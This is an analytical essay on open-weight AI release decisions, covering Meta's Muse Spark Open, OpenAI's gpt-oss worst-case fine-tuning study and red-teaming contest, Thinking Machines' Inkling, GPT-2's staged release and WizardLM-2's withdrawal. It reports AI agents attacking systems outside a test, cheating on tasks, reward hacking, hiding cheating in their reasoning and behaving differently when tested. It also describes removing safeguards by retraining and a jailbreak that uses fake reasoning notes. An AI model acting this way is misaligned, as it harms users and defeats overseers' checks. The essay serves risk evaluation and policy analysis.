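Meta published the larger model's weights on October 15, more than nine weeks after promising to release them within a few weeks. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) doesn't explain the delay or mention the break-in. Meta writes that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it therefore gave this model additional safety training, which may account for some of the delay. The announcement doesn't give a version number, but one of its image files is labeled 1.2, which fits Meta's promise in August.

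The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at each step. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with about a terabyte of memory between them. Retraining a model of this size is much harder than retraining Muse Glimmer, but Meta suggests software for it. Seven companies offered hosted access from the first day, and other sites, including Hugging Face, offered the weights.

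Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and wrote that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release." It had evaluated the model under a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so it may not have applied the April rules. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised that a full evaluation report would be "available soon," so people could download the weights before they could read Meta's full case for releasing them. They also couldn't expect results from the Trump administration's voluntary safety tests, which Reuters had reported in August would not cover open-weight models.

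The extra safety training should help honest users, who run the model mostly unmodified. It is less clear how the training could lower a high rating if an attacker can retrain the model. Meta might have shown that its new safeguards resist retraining, though that would go well beyond what other researchers have achieved. It might also have judged that the model adds little to what people can already download.

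Meta's earlier results give that second argument some support. In April, Meta measured how well Muse Spark could help attackers overcome the obstacles that normally hold them back, and compared it with three unnamed open models. Muse Spark scored higher than the best of them on chemical threats (66.7 percent to 53.3), lower on biological threats (50.0 to 56.3), and the same on carrying out an operation. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 89.1 and 48.0 percent on two tests of biological knowledge, close to Muse Spark 1.1's 89.0 and 52.0. So an attacker may have gained little from Muse Spark Open in biology, if version 1.2 was not much more capable than 1.1.

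That argument is only about criminals, so it does little to address the break-in. For an honest user, the question is whether this model is more likely to attack the wrong system than the model they would otherwise have used.

Meta reasonably argues that publishing a model lets the wider community inspect it independently and improve the science of risk evaluation. Researchers can now build their own version of Irregular's test, remove the model's refusals, and count how often Muse Spark Open attacks a target outside the exercise. They could not have done all of this with a hosted model. But they can start only once Meta can no longer withdraw the weights.

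Three days before this release, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model, and offered it only as a hosted service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance. Meta was evidently still willing to hold back weights when it judged a model too capable or too valuable to publish, but neither reason depends on how the model behaved in testing.

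Before it published anything, Meta could have tested for a repeat of the break-in with little effort, using a test like the one the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra, in which the internet appeared to be open. If Muse Spark Open attacked outside targets in 12 percent of runs, as Astra did when its instructions didn't mention the internet, 25 runs would have had about a 96 percent chance of showing at least one attack (1 − 0.88²⁵). A few hundred more runs, with and without refusals and with an explicit instruction to stay inside the exercise, would have given users an estimate of how often the model attacks and a precaution to take.

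## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing the worst case before release

Before publishing the weights of their models, OpenAI and Thinking Machines tried to find out what other people could turn the models into. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and Thinking Machines tested Inkling a year later. Neither company reported an incident like ROME's or Meta's, but their method has become an example for other developers. It was designed to measure what criminals could do with the weights, so it doesn't show how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it.

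### Two postponements

OpenAI first planned to release gpt-oss before the end of June 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*, Altman delayed the release because the research team had made unexpected progress and wanted more time.

The second delay was about safety. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and to "review high-risk areas," and gave no new date. Gizmodo (2025) quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led the research, also said the model "can't be deprecated." Altman added that this kind of release was new for OpenAI, which had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2, released in stages in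 2019.

OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks later than planned. It never explained which areas needed review, so outsiders can't tell whether staff had seen something worrying or hadn't finished the review. Either way, the delay did little harm. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible," and the people who had to wait can now keep the model forever.

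### Training the dangerous version first

Developers had usually judged an open-weight model by how often it refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. So before release, the team at OpenAI retrained a nearly final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

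The team first ran extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did not get worse on general tests.

For biology, the team then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores. The team also used public question sets and material written with experts. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into published procedures, then trained gpt-oss to spot them.

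For hacking, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, giving it a command line and a web browser. Solutions to many of these exercises are online, so the team blocked the sites that hosted them and any page containing the answer. It reported seeing no cheating with the browser, one of the study's few observations about how the model behaved rather than how well it performed. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but OpenAI's agents went to far greater lengths to get answers a year later, so the result can't be assumed to hold for stronger models.

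The study also tested an earlier safeguard. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half when pretraining gpt-oss, but had not done so for the closed model o4-mini. The two models were about equally good at biology once the team had removed their refusals. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering failed. They suggest that success depends on the details of the filtering, since other groups have removed much more of a model's biological knowledge.

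### How it scored

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold, which made it a useful comparison. The policy requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model, and the team had just trained the safeguards away. If the result had been High, it's hard to see how OpenAI could have published the weights under its own rules, though it didn't write that it would have cancelled the release.

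| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making biological threats | About 20% | Lower | About equal |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About equal to the best |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |
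| Professional hacking exercises | None measured | About three points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | None measured | Both 0% | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the experts, but it still did worse than they did at finding errors in procedures. That was a major reason for the conclusion that it was below High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1.

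The extra training barely improved its hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, 74 percent of the time it didn't try to browse. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits or giving up and guessing.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again. They used the formula

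chance of success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. If *α* were 1, the attempts would be independent, as in the calculation for Meta's ten tries. A smaller *α* means that the attempts resemble each other, so repeating them helps less. Fitted to the scores, the formula gave 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional exercises. An attacker looking for flaws in a copied program could afford that many, but an attacker on a live network would probably be noticed first.

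The team compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with other open models that it hadn't retrained, and retraining could have made those models more dangerous too. The comparison therefore errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look worse relative to the other models. However, the team used small datasets and simple tools, so it may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could do with gpt-oss. The estimate will also become outdated, because people can apply training methods from 2026 and later to the same weights.

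### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, gave them some unpublished details, and answered their questions for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. For example, it added training data on faulty procedures and built the test with unpublished procedures, so the model could not have seen the answers online.

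OpenAI explained why it turned down the other three urgent requests. One reviewer wanted the model to choose the best of several attempts in every test. OpenAI had already tried this in some tests, so it expected little gain from doing it in the rest. Another reviewer suggested calculating how far an open model could fill in for a closed one that refuses to answer. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused these questions.

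The third request was to drop the test on published lab procedures from the criteria for a High rating, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it saw it as a unique signal. That is defensible, but gpt-oss failed the test, so keeping it made a High rating less likely. The new test with unpublished procedures supports OpenAI's decision, since gpt-oss fell short on that one too.

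OpenAI neither adopted nor described the remaining eight recommendations, which were less urgent. The ones it did describe are about measuring biological and hacking skill, and none covers how gpt-oss behaves as an agent when its user means no harm.

### Faults that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI was fairly open in the card about the released models' ordinary faults. In a test of short factual questions without web search, gpt-oss-120b answered 78 percent wrong, the smaller gpt-oss-20b 91 percent, and o4-mini 75 percent. On questions about people, the figures were 49, 53, and 36 percent, respectively.

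Both models were also worse than o4-mini at prioritizing instructions by authority. OpenAI trains its models to obey the operator of a service over its users, and tested this by having users try to extract a password or a forbidden phrase. It didn't know why the open models did worse, but warned that developers may be less able to use the operator's instructions to block abuse of gpt-oss. Such instructions can also reduce a model's own misbehavior. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, telling an agent not to use the internet cut Astra's attacks thirtyfold. A model that follows instructions less reliably may benefit less from the same precaution.

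OpenAI also put no pressure on the models' written reasoning during training, so that developers could monitor it for misbehavior. Google's later experiment, in which such pressure made a model hide its cheating, suggests this was a good decision. But the reasoning can contain false or offensive material, and OpenAI advised developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

The card has no results for sabotage, reward hacking or unauthorized access to other systems. OpenAI asked the public to look for such behavior after the release.

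### A contest held after the release

On the day it published the weights, OpenAI opened a contest to find new faults in gpt-oss-20b, with $500,000 in prizes. It wanted people to explore topics including reward hacking, deception, hidden motivations, sabotage and data theft (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). These resemble the development incidents that the pre-release study left out. More than 5,900 people took part and submitted over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

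Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. that got around the model's order of authority by adding fake reasoning to a request, such as a note claiming that a user with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. They used the model's internal activity to show that it processed the note much like its own reasoning about policy. The trick also worked on o4-mini.

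Durner, who won an honorable mention, studied signs that the model performs differently when it recognizes a test. If gpt-oss underperforms in tests, a capability score could be too low. This is less likely in the adversarial study than in an ordinary test because its training rewarded the model for scoring as high as it could, but tests of the model's behavior lack that safeguard. Another winner, Holistic AI, compared tests of the model alone with tests of it working as an agent, and concluded that companies need to oversee the whole system. Holistic AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells software for such oversight, but the experiments on cheating models, which behaved well in chat and badly as agents, also support it.

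The contest's findings could not change the weights people had already downloaded. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but asked whether its findings would lead to changes or only to documentation. OpenAI could use them to improve later models, but to improve gpt-oss it would have had to hold the contest on a hosted version first. Entrants had three weeks, so this would have roughly doubled the July delay, and judging and repairs would have added more time. A hosted contest would also have ruled out some of the best work, since Ye and Jasmine C. needed the weights to examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI could have given a few vetted teams access to the weights before the release and still opened the contest to everyone afterward.

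### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026. It has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at each step. Even its compact form needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory. Most of its training after pretraining was reinforcement learning, in which it made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

In its launch post, Thinking Machines disclosed two behaviors it hadn't planned. Inkling's written reasoning became terser during training and lost much of its grammar, though the company found it still readable. The only part of the scoring that encouraged this was a penalty for length. In one coding test, Inkling got a small number of its solutions from the web, so the company scored those runs as zero. Both behaviors are minor, and the company deserves credit for disclosing them. But the post doesn't report whether anyone checked the 30 million attempts for unauthorized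 acts. An act that happened once in 100,000 attempts would have happened about 300 times.

The company tested Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, for knowledge of weapons and hacking, for general misuse, and for responses to harmful requests in text, images and audio. It also hired four outside testers. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI tested weapons knowledge and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

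Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned helpful-only versions of both models, as OpenAI did in the first step of its study, and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. It found these versions comparable to existing open models but published no scores. It doesn't describe training them further to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did in its second step, so its estimate of the worst case is probably lower than OpenAI's method would have produced.

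### What Apollo found

Of the four outside tests, Apollo's is the most relevant to misbehavior, but almost none of its results are public. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has one sentence on loss of control, reporting that the company evaluated "agentic capability, strategic deception, and sabotage potential" and found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities." The card includes no rates and doesn't name Apollo. The company's policy statement names Apollo but reports only a joint conclusion for all four testers, who found no capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

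Apollo Research usually publishes a line or two about its own findings. Its *Scheming research* lists findings for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but had no entry for Inkling as of August 2026.

The published sentence also doesn't include how often Inkling deceived or sabotaged in Apollo's tests, or how often it mentioned being tested. Someone downloading the model would want both figures because, as with Muse Glimmer, lower skill doesn't imply better behavior.

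This matters in practice for Inkling because its developer encourages people to let it act. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines asked the model to retrain itself never to use the letter "e." Inkling did as it was told. It wrote the training job, ran it, checked the result and prepared the new version to replace itself, all in about 27 minutes. Someone who gives a model that much access is relying more on how it tends to behave than on its refusing requests.

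### A ladder of access without stop conditions

Thinking Machines published its policy statement after releasing both Inkling models, and the statement describes a more gradual release than the first model had. On July 15, people could use Inkling through several hosts, fine-tune it on the company's Tinker service, and download it. Inkling-Small's release was closer to a staged one, because the company previewed the model that day and held back the weights until it finished testing 15 days later.

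The published model may have differed from the preview, though. Inkling-Small scored 52.7 percent on a test of command-line work in July's launch post and 64.7 percent in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Its score on FORTRESS, a test of refusing requests about weapons and violence, fell from 75.6 to 71.6 percent. The company may have trained the model further or changed how it ran the tests. If it trained the model further, what it learned from people using the preview applies only partly to the published model. Staged access is more informative when the developer keeps the weights unchanged between stages, or repeats the earlier checks after changing them.

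The company designed its stages for misuse, but each could also reveal misbehavior:

| Stage | What Thinking Machines wants from it | What it could reveal about misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use by selected defenders | A head start on finding and fixing weaknesses | How the model acts on long tasks with real tools |
| Hosted use by the public, with monitoring | Patterns of misuse | Rare acts that small tests miss |
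| Hosted fine-tuning | Defensive tools built on the model | Whether harmless retraining brings back a repaired fault |
| Access to the weights for vetted researchers | Studies of safeguards and of the most the model can do | Hidden tendencies and what triggers them |
| Downloadable weights | Wide use and independent research | Anything outsiders find, but too late to withdraw the model |

Monitored public use is valuable because of its scale. If an agent makes an unauthorized connection in one session out of 10,000, a test with 500 runs has only about a 5 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). If people ran 5,000 agent sessions a day during a 15-day preview, the developer could expect seven or eight cases. To notice them, the developer would have to monitor network traffic, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did when it caught ROME.

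Besides the evidence needed for each step, Thinking Machines has yet to settle how uncertainty should affect a decision, which changes should halt progress up the ladder, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promises to publish stop conditions later. For misbehavior, the developer could simply commit to pausing if an agent reaches an outside system without permission and staff can't trace the cause to the environment within a week. Writing this down beforehand matters because people weighing an incident close to a launch date have strong reasons to find it minor.

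### Why "no worse than existing models" can miss misbehavior

Both companies based their decisions largely on marginal risk. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological skill available in open models, and Thinking Machines found that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This reasoning works fairly well for criminals, because they can choose whichever available model helps them most. A new model that helps them less than that one gives them almost nothing.

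Harm to honest users builds up differently. They don't look for the worst-behaved model. Each of them uses some model, and the harm is the sum of what all those models do. Suppose a new model takes over *u* tasks a month from an older one and attracts *v* tasks that people would not otherwise have given to any model. If *m* is the rate of harmful acts per task, the release changes the monthly number of such acts by

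*u*(*m*_new − *m*_old) + *v* *m*_new

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *u* is 1,000,000, *v* is 200,000, and the old model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks. If the new model misbehaves once in 1,000, the release adds 900 + 200 = 1,100 harmful acts a month, even if the two models score the same on biology and hacking. If the new model behaves as well as the old one, the release still adds 20, because people are using AI for more tasks. If it misbehaves only once in 20,000 tasks, the monthly total of harmful acts falls by 40. So marginal reasoning can also favor a release because of the model's behavior, but only if the developer has measured *m*.

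A model's skill is a poor guide to *m*. In EleutherAI's experiment on fooling a program checker, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35 percent of the new tricks when asked to, so they would have scored the same on a test of what they could do. But when they weren't asked, gpt-oss-20b used the tricks in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent.

### A baseline that moves

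Marginal risk also depends on when the comparison is made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead. While OpenAI was still testing, other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that, because of their progress, gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The new models strengthened the case for release even though gpt-oss had not changed. Including them was fair, since a criminal could download Kimi K2 by then, but it means that a developer can make a risky release look safer by waiting for a competitor to release first.

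A model's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. In July, Thinking Machines reported that Inkling's score of 78.0 percent on FORTRESS was the best among the open models it had compared. Two weeks later, the company's model card for Inkling-Small included MiniMax M2.7, which scored 86.3 percent.

Bengio and colleagues warned that small additions compound. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some measure of danger, and experts agree that 60 would be unacceptable. If each new release beats the best existing model by 3 points, and each developer calls that a small addition, the fourth release scores 62. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's High threshold does that for biology and hacking, because it doesn't change when rivals improve. Thinking Machines named no fixed limit, but it wrote that matching existing models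 was "important but not sufficient," and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound made harmful abilities easier to use.

Neither company set either kind of limit for misbehavior. A relative limit would be hard to apply because it requires knowing how often existing open models misbehave, which their developers seldom publish. ROME, for example, has been part of the baseline since January 2026, but there is no published count of its violations, so nobody can show that a new coding agent is no worse.

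## GPT-2 and WizardLM-2: weights released in stages and weights withdrawn

Long before Thinking Machines proposed its ladder of access, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019 because it feared misuse. In 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them within hours because it realized it had skipped a required test. Neither model had misbehaved, but enough time has passed to judge what the delay and the withdrawal achieved. OpenAI also had a training accident in 2019 that was much more like a development incident.

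### Four sizes in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI told Synced (2019), a technology news site, that the ability to generate text on chosen subjects had clear potential for "significant abuse." MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI moved to what it called a "staged release" only in May, so the company was revising its earlier refusal to publish the larger versions.

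| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from larger versions and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model-sharing agreement for partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

Even the largest version of GPT-2 has about a twentieth as many weights as ROME. Each stage was also a permanent release of a different model, so OpenAI could withhold the next size but couldn't take back one it had already published. Thinking Machines' stages widen access to a single model.

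### What OpenAI looked for between stages

OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. By August, four outside institutions were studying both the 774-million-weight model and the full-size one. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas studied whether software could recognize text from fine-tuned versions.

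Some results were worrying. In one group of participants in the Cornell study, 72 percent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far." This was weak evidence that misuse was rare, because nobody could reliably recognize GPT-2's writing. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and 1,000 of every 100,000 articles online came from GPT-2, it would flag 950 of those and 4,950 written by people. Only 16 percent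 of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. With that accuracy on both human and GPT-2 text, 91 percent of the alarms would be correct.

### Whether the last stage could still have been stopped

In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-weight version could change the plan. Middlebury's propaganda models were the kind of finding that might have changed it, but OpenAI released the full model anyway. Because OpenAI had never specified what would make it stop, outsiders can't tell whether any realistic finding would have prevented the release.

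OpenAI became more willing to release the largest model because people gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the second-largest. The increase from the 355-million-weight model, which scored 6.07, to the second-largest had been more than three times as large, but OpenAI had already released both of those models. Comparing a model only with the one before it leaves out such earlier increases, and judging each new open model against the best existing one has the same weakness.

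By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Yet nobody had published a model the size of the full GPT-2. Hugging Face had decided against releasing the large GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were holding back the larger versions of a similar model, and the startup AI21 Labs had limited itself to a size that others had already released. The delay lasted as long as it did partly because competitors cooperated. Such cooperation would be harder to arrange among today's developers of open-weight models, who are more numerous and compete commercially.

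The cooperation ended before the final stage. By November, others had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it was continuing as planned to give the field a test case of a full staged release. Withholding the final weights at that point would have done little to keep such models from anyone.

Critics had objected from the start. Some, quoted in the Wikipedia article *GPT 2*, thought OpenAI had no evidence that the model could do what the company feared. *The Gradient*, an online AI magazine, published an open letter that compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did little lasting damage because everyone knows photographs can be faked. That is a good reason to tell the public about a technology early, but people can learn what a tool does without having a copy of it. Others suspected OpenAI's motives, particularly after it launched a for-profit division in March.

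The critics were right that the feared wave of misuse didn't appear during those nine months. But that doesn't show whether the delay helped, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The clearest gain was that researchers could study the full model while OpenAI could still withhold it. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), recommended that outside auditors examine models during staged releases, and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. With such a board, auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

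The time between stages also matters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart, whereas Thinking Machines held back Inkling-Small's weights for 15 days. A leak can also cut a stage short. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and intended to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

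### A reversed sign

In September 2019, between GPT-2's last two stages, OpenAI disclosed that one of its training runs had gone badly wrong overnight. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described training GPT-2 to write in ways that people liked. Paid labelers chose the best of four continuations of a text, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

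*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*)/*ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score for continuation *y* of text *x*. The rest is a penalty for drifting from natural language. It compares the probabilities that the model in training (*π*) and the original model (*ρ*) assign to *y*, and *β* sets the penalty's strength. Without this penalty, the model learned to write nonsense that scored highly.

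Someone reorganizing the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals canceled out in the second term, so the model in effect maximized

−*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*)/*ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Training therefore pushed the model toward fluent text that the labelers would like least. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent.

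The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeler could halt a run. In some of their experiments, labelers rated new outputs throughout training and returned their ratings within about half an hour. If this was one of those runs, labelers were reading the output for much of the night and had no way to stop it. Their low ratings would also have made the reward model more accurate at giving such outputs low scores, and with the sign reversed, training would have pushed the language model to produce more of them.

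Ziegler and colleagues described the accident in a short section of its own, and OpenAI described it again in a public post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). They also published code, some of the labelers' choices, and fine-tuned versions of the smallest GPT-2. The instructions for using these files, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, don't mention the accident.

That omission matters much less than the one in ROME's model card. The researchers knew the exact cause and could correct the code and retrain from an untouched copy of GPT-2, so nothing from the bad run needed to remain in the weights. They didn't say they had fixed the bug, but labelers preferred their finished model for cheerful text to the original GPT-2 in 88 percent of comparisons, which would be impossible with a reversed reward. The published models were smaller than that one, but anyone could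 check them by reading a few samples. In the earlier decision model, *L* was close to 1, and the accident gave no reason to delay release.

A milder fault in the same project lasted longer. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences 98 percent of the time. Labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, probably because copied sentences are quick to check. The researchers disagreed with the labelers but did not notice and penalize the copying during training, so it remained in the finished model. How alarming a fault looks is evidently a poor guide to whether it will last.

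The next reversal could come from the reward model itself rather than a simple coding error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preferences from a single subject area, which inverted its preferences in seven others. Rewriting the training code wouldn't fix this fault, and retraining with the same reward model would give the new weights the same inverted preferences. A developer would therefore need to test the reward model before relying on a clean restart.

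### WizardLM-2 goes up and comes down

WizardLM was a group of Microsoft researchers in Beijing. Their announcement of WizardLM-2 is dated Monday, April 15, 2024. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which quotes The Information, puts the release on Tuesday, possibly because of the time difference. The team built the largest version, which had 141 billion weights, by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

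Microsoft removed the model within hours. On April 16 the team apologized on X, saying it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process," toxicity testing, and was completing the test quickly. It said it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the post.

According to Slashdot, Microsoft already required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it would create violent or disturbing content, among other things. But the researchers evidently could upload WizardLM-2's weights without that approval. A company could prevent this by giving the password for its public account only to people who have seen the board's decision.

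### How far the copies spread

Several people who had downloaded the weights before Microsoft deleted them soon uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. The team had used the Apache 2.0 license, as ROME's developers later did, and a developer can't revoke the permissions that license gives.

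The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that had rushed to host it, described a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed it was toxic. In July 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the page for one unofficial copy, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, far more than ROME's official page had shown. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) shows that the commercial host was still offering the withdrawn model in May 2026.

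People who download that copy get the team's original description, including its performance claims, but no mention of the missed test. When Microsoft withdrew the model, it also took down the blog post that the description relied on. On April 16, a user named xzuyn replaced the links with archived versions (*Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*). Volunteers were maintaining the documentation within a day, and Microsoft had given up the one page where most downloaders would have seen a warning. It could have removed the files and left the page up with a notice.

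Other users lost models that had nothing to do with the missed test. All Global News' *Tencent Hires WizardLM Team from Microsoft AI* reports that the removal extended to other WizardLM models, which together had more than 100,000 downloads a month. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, apologized for the disruption to open-source projects and tried to reach the team and Microsoft.

### The missing test

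Microsoft does not appear to have published the result of its toxicity test or officially restored the weights. Around the end of 2024, Hugging Face's *WizardLM Team* page listed ten models, none updated since January, before WizardLM-2 came out. The group's other Hugging Face account, *WizardLM*, had no public models in June 2026. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the group left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent in May 2025. That move made an official return of the weights less likely.

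OctoAI and a testing company called Vijil, which were both selling related services, ran their own test of WizardLM-2 in the week of its release. The model scored 98.33 overall on 9,900 provocative prompts, where 100 means no toxic answers. Mixtral 8x22B, the model it was built from, scored 89.46. Their table mistakenly gives an older Mixtral model, trained to follow instructions, an overall score of 92.93, which is lower than its score in any single category. The other two overall scores are simple averages of nine category scores, and the same method gives the older model 98.49. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as well behaved on this test as a popular existing model.

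WizardLM-2 did slightly worse on deliberate attacks, failing 2 of 50 prompts while the other models failed none, but that difference is too small to mean much. On this evidence, Microsoft withdrew a model that would probably have passed, and anyone who wanted toxic text could already get more of it from Mixtral's original weights.

OpenAI's partners studied the full GPT-2 while OpenAI could still decide not to publish it, whereas Microsoft's test of WizardLM-2 came too late to affect who had the model. Vijil needed only a few days to run nearly 10,000 prompts, so Microsoft could have run a similar test before the release with a very short delay.

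## What model cards for open weights tell the people who download them

Most developers keep their models' download pages up, though Microsoft deleted the one for WizardLM-2. The main text on these pages is the model card. Some developers use the card to describe what went wrong in development, but more often they describe it in a launch post, a technical report or a footnote.

### Why cards suit test scores better than incidents

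Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) describes the cards as setting out permitted uses, warning against unsuitable ones, and disclosing expected risks, such as a medical model's tendency to miss rare conditions. Hugging Face's template has a section for test methods and results and another headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations."

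A fixed test fits well in a model card because the developer can report a score for the weights it is about to publish, and anyone who has those weights can repeat the test. A training incident is harder to report this way. It happened to an earlier version of the weights, in an environment that users don't have, and perhaps only once, and the developer may not know the cause.

If a model misbehaves during development, the developer can run the finished model on the same tasks and report the result in the model card. A result such as "no violations in 2,000 episodes" would fit there as easily as a programming score. Without that rerun, the developer can only describe the incident in prose, and a prose description is easier to leave out.

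### How often cards mention risks

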